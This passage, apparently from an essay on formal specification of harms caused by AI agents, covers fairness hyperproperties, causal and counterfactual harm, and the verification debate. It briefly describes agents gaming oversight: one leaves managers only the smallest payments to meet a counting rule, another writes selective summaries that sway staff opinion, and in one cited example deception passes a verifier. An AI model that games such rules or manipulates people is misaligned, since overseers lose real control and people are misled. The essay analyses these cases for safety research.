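| Invite everyone with a certificate | yes | 50% and 50% | 80% and 40% |
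| Invite A with a certificate and B without | no | 50% and 50% | 80% and 60% |

Under the second policy the trait matters in every case, yet the rates in the third column are equal. The first policy ignores the trait, and its rates differ widely in the last column. Teuber and Beckert prove that equal treatment guarantees equal rates if the trait is statistically independent of the rest of the application, which is rarely true of real applicants.

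Both populations contain all four kinds of applicant, so each policy has the same set of possible runs in the last two columns, and only the proportions change. Demographic parity is therefore not a hyperproperty of plain traces, because whether a hyperproperty holds depends only on the set of runs. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) calls group and individual fairness "radically different" and predicts that they will need different verification methods.

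Probabilistic logics can state such rules. *HyperPCTL* (2018) introduces one that compares probabilities across runs, and gives an algorithm for checking its formulas on Markov chains, which are systems where the current state determines the probabilities of the next. Markov decision processes also contain choices without known probabilities. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves that no algorithm can check every formula of its more general logic on these models.

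A monitor can also estimate the rates from one long log of many applicants. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that update their estimate after every event and attach an error bound, on the assumption that the unknown system behaves like a Markov chain. *FairMon* (2026) adds operators for conditional probabilities to stream-based monitoring, so the specification closely resembles the mathematical definition. But the firm needs many applicants to get a precise estimate. With 100 in each group and invitation rates near 50 per cent, the usual 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points.

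"Differ only in the trait" is also not entirely clear. If nearly everyone in group B lives in one district, an agent that rejects that district's postcode can satisfy the 2-safety rule. The obvious repair is to ask what the application, including the postcode, would have looked like if the applicant had belonged to the other group. This requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each quantity depends on others.

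Teuber and Beckert adapt an example about car insurance in which the two readings conflict. The insurer wants to charge aggressive drivers more but sees only gender and engine power. In the model, gender is 0 or 1, aggressiveness runs from 0 to 1, and engine power is 3 × gender + 8 × aggressiveness. Two drivers of different gender who both have an aggressiveness of 0.5 therefore have engines of power 4 and 7. An insurer that ignores gender and surcharges every engine above 6 charges only one of them extra. An insurer that uses gender can calculate aggressiveness exactly and treat these two drivers alike. But it then treats two drivers with engines of power 7 differently if one has an aggressiveness of 0.5 and the other 0.875. Gender is the only difference the insurer can see between those two, so the policy that is fairer under the causal model violates the 2-safety rule.

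*Equalized odds*, another common rule, requires the agent to invite similar shares of the suitable applicants in each group, and similar shares of the unsuitable ones. The firm never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job, so it can't tell from its log whether the agent complies.

### What would have happened otherwise

Many people would define harm itself by such a comparison: an action harms me if I would have been better off without it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, make this precise with a causal model, a utility for each outcome and a *default* utility. An action harms a person if

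- the person's utility in the actual outcome is below the default, and
- taking this action instead of some alternative caused the actual outcome instead of a better one.

The harm is *strict* if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something even worse.

Whether an action counts as harm depends heavily on how "caused" is defined. Suppose the agent deletes a customer's only copy of a file at 10:00, and the disk fails at 10:01. The customer would have lost the file anyway, so simply comparing the outcomes with and without the deletion shows no harm. The definition lets us hold some facts fixed while changing the action. One such fact is that the disk failure did not destroy this file, which was already gone. If we hold that fixed and the agent leaves the file alone, the file survives, so the deletion caused the loss. Beckers and colleagues use the same reasoning for a man who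 dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him.

The default depends on expectations. In one example, a diner who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who could count on one, but not a waiter in a country where tips are unusual, even though logs of the two meals could be identical. Whether a harm is strict also depends on which alternatives were available. Suppose a self-driving car swerves into a fence and injures its driver, Bob, less badly than the collision it avoided would have. If the car could only swerve or do nothing, it harmed Bob but not strictly. If it could also have alerted him, and he would then have escaped unhurt, the harm was strict. A log of what the car did can't show which options its makers should have given it.

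More data doesn't always settle how much harm an action does, because the answer also depends on how harm is defined. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) considers a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both leave 80 per cent alive. The paper counts the patients who die but would have survived untreated, which gives no harm for treatment 1 and 10 per cent for treatment 2. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gets 16 and 20 per cent, because it also compares each treatment with the other and takes a cure as the default outcome.

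The 10 per cent figure assumes that patients killed by treatment 2 were as likely as other patients to have survived untreated. A trial, however large, would show only that half of patients survive without treatment and 20 per cent die with it. The harm is zero if everyone the treatment kills would have died anyway, and 20 per cent if they would all have lived. No trial can determine which is true, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

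Temporal logic can also express claims about what would have happened. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) adds operators for "if φ had been true, ψ would have been true" and for the weaker "might have been true". The user supplies a *universe* of possible traces and a relation that determines which traces are closer to the actual one. For example, the relation could count one trace as closer than another if it makes only some of the other's changes to the actual trace.

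There may be no closest traces where φ is true, so we can't always evaluate the counterfactual by checking ψ on them. Suppose the agent buys compute every hour forever, and we ask what would have happened if it had eventually stopped. Whichever hour it stops, a trace in which it stops an hour later changes fewer purchases and is therefore closer. Finkbeiner and Siber's definition doesn't require a closest trace. For every trace t₁ in the universe that satisfies φ, there must be a trace t₂ that also satisfies φ and is at least as close to the actual trace, such that every trace satisfying φ that is at least as close as t₂ also satisfies ψ.

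An algorithm can provably evaluate such formulas on any trace that ends in a repeating loop, provided that an extension of LTL can describe both the universe and the closeness relation. So the firm can write "if the agent had not deleted the backup, someone would have restored the file" and get a definite answer. But the answer depends on whether the universe includes traces in which a backup exists and nobody uses it, which the firm has to decide before running the algorithm.

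### Harms outside any one log

Suppose the agent writes daily summaries for the staff. Every sentence in them is accurate, but they mention supplier A's late deliveries more often than supplier B's. After six months the staff think A is unreliable, although the two suppliers are equally punctual. The log contains the summaries but not the staff's opinion of A.

Some logics can express uncertain beliefs. *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, by Herd, Kelly and Stolle, treats each atom as an opinion made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With six observations for a statement and two against, the usual weighting gives 0.6 belief, 0.2 disbelief and 0.2 uncertainty. The opinions are the agent's own, for example about whether there is an obstacle ahead. To apply the method to the staff, the firm would have to survey them and add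 their answers to the log. The survey would still not show whether the summaries changed their minds, because that also depends on what they would have believed without the summaries.

Harm to a society also depends on how it is distributed. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. The totals are equal, but most people would object more if all 1,000 came from one poor minority than if they were picked by chance. The paper therefore adds a penalty when the average harm in some group exceeds the overall average by a set amount. The groups must be listed in advance, and the list can't contain every possible group, because then the 1,000 people picked by chance would also count as a group and both policies would incur the penalty.

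A limit on the combined actions of agents with different owners can be stated, but the data needed to check it may be hard to get. Suppose fifty firms' agents each buy 2 per cent of the month's supply of a medical component, leaving none for hospitals. A rule that these agents must together leave at least 40 per cent for others puts a ceiling on a shared total, as the rule for the ten instances did. One firm ran those instances, so it could collect their logs and divide the budget between them. Nobody has the authority to do either for the fifty firms, which may also regard their purchases as trade secrets. A single seller would know the total, but if there were several sellers, someone such as a regulator would have to collect the figures.

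### Harms without an agreed definition

People disagree about what manipulation is, so there is no accepted atom for it. "The agent said something false" excludes the summaries above and includes honest mistakes. "The agent changed someone's choice in a way the person would reject on understanding it" fits more cases, but it depends on beliefs and on what the person would have thought. It also includes an agent that nags the director into seeing a doctor, if the director resents the nagging now and is grateful next year.

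Gradual loss of human influence is as hard to define. Suppose that after a year the managers approve every payment the agent proposes. They may have found that its proposals are good, or they may have stopped reading them, and the log of approvals would be the same in both cases. The firm could add an ordinary counting rule that requires managers to choose at least 20 of every 100 payments themselves, but the agent can satisfy it by leaving them the 20 smallest. Counting by value prevents this, but the agent still decides which suppliers and prices the managers see.

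The main obstacle is the lack of an agreed quantity to measure. Gradualness is a smaller obstacle, because a final limit on an agreed quantity is a safety property, as with the daily total. The limit will be somewhat arbitrary, like a speed limit, but people can accept that.

### The reply that one can always add an atom

A defender of temporal logic could answer that every harm on this list can be written as a formula once someone adds the right atom. For example, with an atom `manipulate`, the rule against manipulation is G ¬manipulate.

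For safety properties of one trace, this reply is provably right. Let P be any safety property, and let `bad` be true at a step exactly when the events so far form a bad prefix of P. A trace violates P exactly when it has a bad prefix, so it satisfies P exactly when it satisfies G ¬bad. The temporal operators therefore never limit which of these properties can be stated, but the labelling function that computes `bad` must now do everything specific to P, such as remembering approvals, adding up amounts or matching suppliers. When a short program can do this, as with the daily total, the firm loses only a formula that people could read and check.

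The reply fails for hidden dependence on a secret. The theorem of Pandey and colleagues (see the section on detecting violations) implies that an atom `leak` computed from a single run is either never true or sometimes wrong. The atom can work only if the labelling function also receives other runs or a model of the agent. Even then, as Pandey and colleagues acknowledge, it can take substantial human judgment to choose which facts the agent may use and which differences matter. A poor choice changes which disclosures count as violations.

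A defender can then add the world model and verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, and define harm as a condition on the model's states. The modellers answer the open questions from the earlier examples by choosing the default utility, the available options, the proportions of applicants and the traces in the universe. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) objects that if the agent's world model is wrong in kind, a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic. In its example, an agent underestimates the risk of detection, so deception passes as the best policy. A model supplied by engineers can be wrong in the same way, even if they choose it carefully.

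An atom such as `manipulate` has a different defect. Two competent people could label the same conversation differently and each defend their answer, and putting the word into a formula doesn't reduce their disagreement.

### The dispute over specifying harm

Dalrymple and colleagues, who advocate formally specified safety, argue that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as infrastructure that already has to meet strict standards. They want developers to have to show that a system is safe if its risk exceeds some level, and they argue that experimental tests alone can't show this. A proof covers every situation in the model, not just the ones someone tested.

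Safety rules also don't need a complete definition of harm. They can use conditions that rule the harm out, even if those conditions forbid some harmless actions too. The daily limit caps losses from fraud without defining fraud. A laboratory that can't say which DNA sequences are dangerous can let its agent order only sequences that biologists already know to be harmless. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that guarantees can apply to some modules of a system and not others. It describes formal world models as hard to build but says they could support precise reasoning about an AI's effects.

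Another argument for writing harm down is that it gives people something to dispute. Beckers and colleagues say the debate over whether the car harmed Bob "cannot even be had" until someone states the causal structure, though they don't expect a causal model to settle it. Similarly, Teuber and Beckert want anyone who certifies a program as fair to publish the assumptions and exceptions behind the proof so that outsiders can challenge them.

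One critic, Andrew Dickson (2024), argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology, unlike programs, lack anything close to complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need far more accurate data about the starting conditions than anyone could collect. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* separates properties, which should always or never be true, from specifications, which may or may not ensure them. On that view, proving that an agent meets its specification leaves open the more important question of whether it ensures those properties. Dantas and colleagues found no approach in their survey that was sound, complete, scalable and tied to real meanings while leaving the agent useful.

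Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, goes further and argues from information theory that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept such as harm must be incomplete. If we measure a specification's information about harm in the same way as Shannon leakage, that information is incomplete exactly when some uncertainty about harm remains. An argument of this kind therefore depends on the concept staying ambiguous after the specification is written, which is plausible for "harm" in general but false for "more than 20,000 euros left the account today".

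The strength of each side's case varies with the harm. A bank's ledger is a nearly complete model of the firm's payments, so Dickson's objection has little force there. For DNA, the advocates' cautious list works, but it blocks research on anything new. For gradual loss of human influence, the advocates would need a set of actions they know to be safe, and it is hard to see what would belong in it, because even good advice, given often enough, may lead the managers to stop deciding for themselves.
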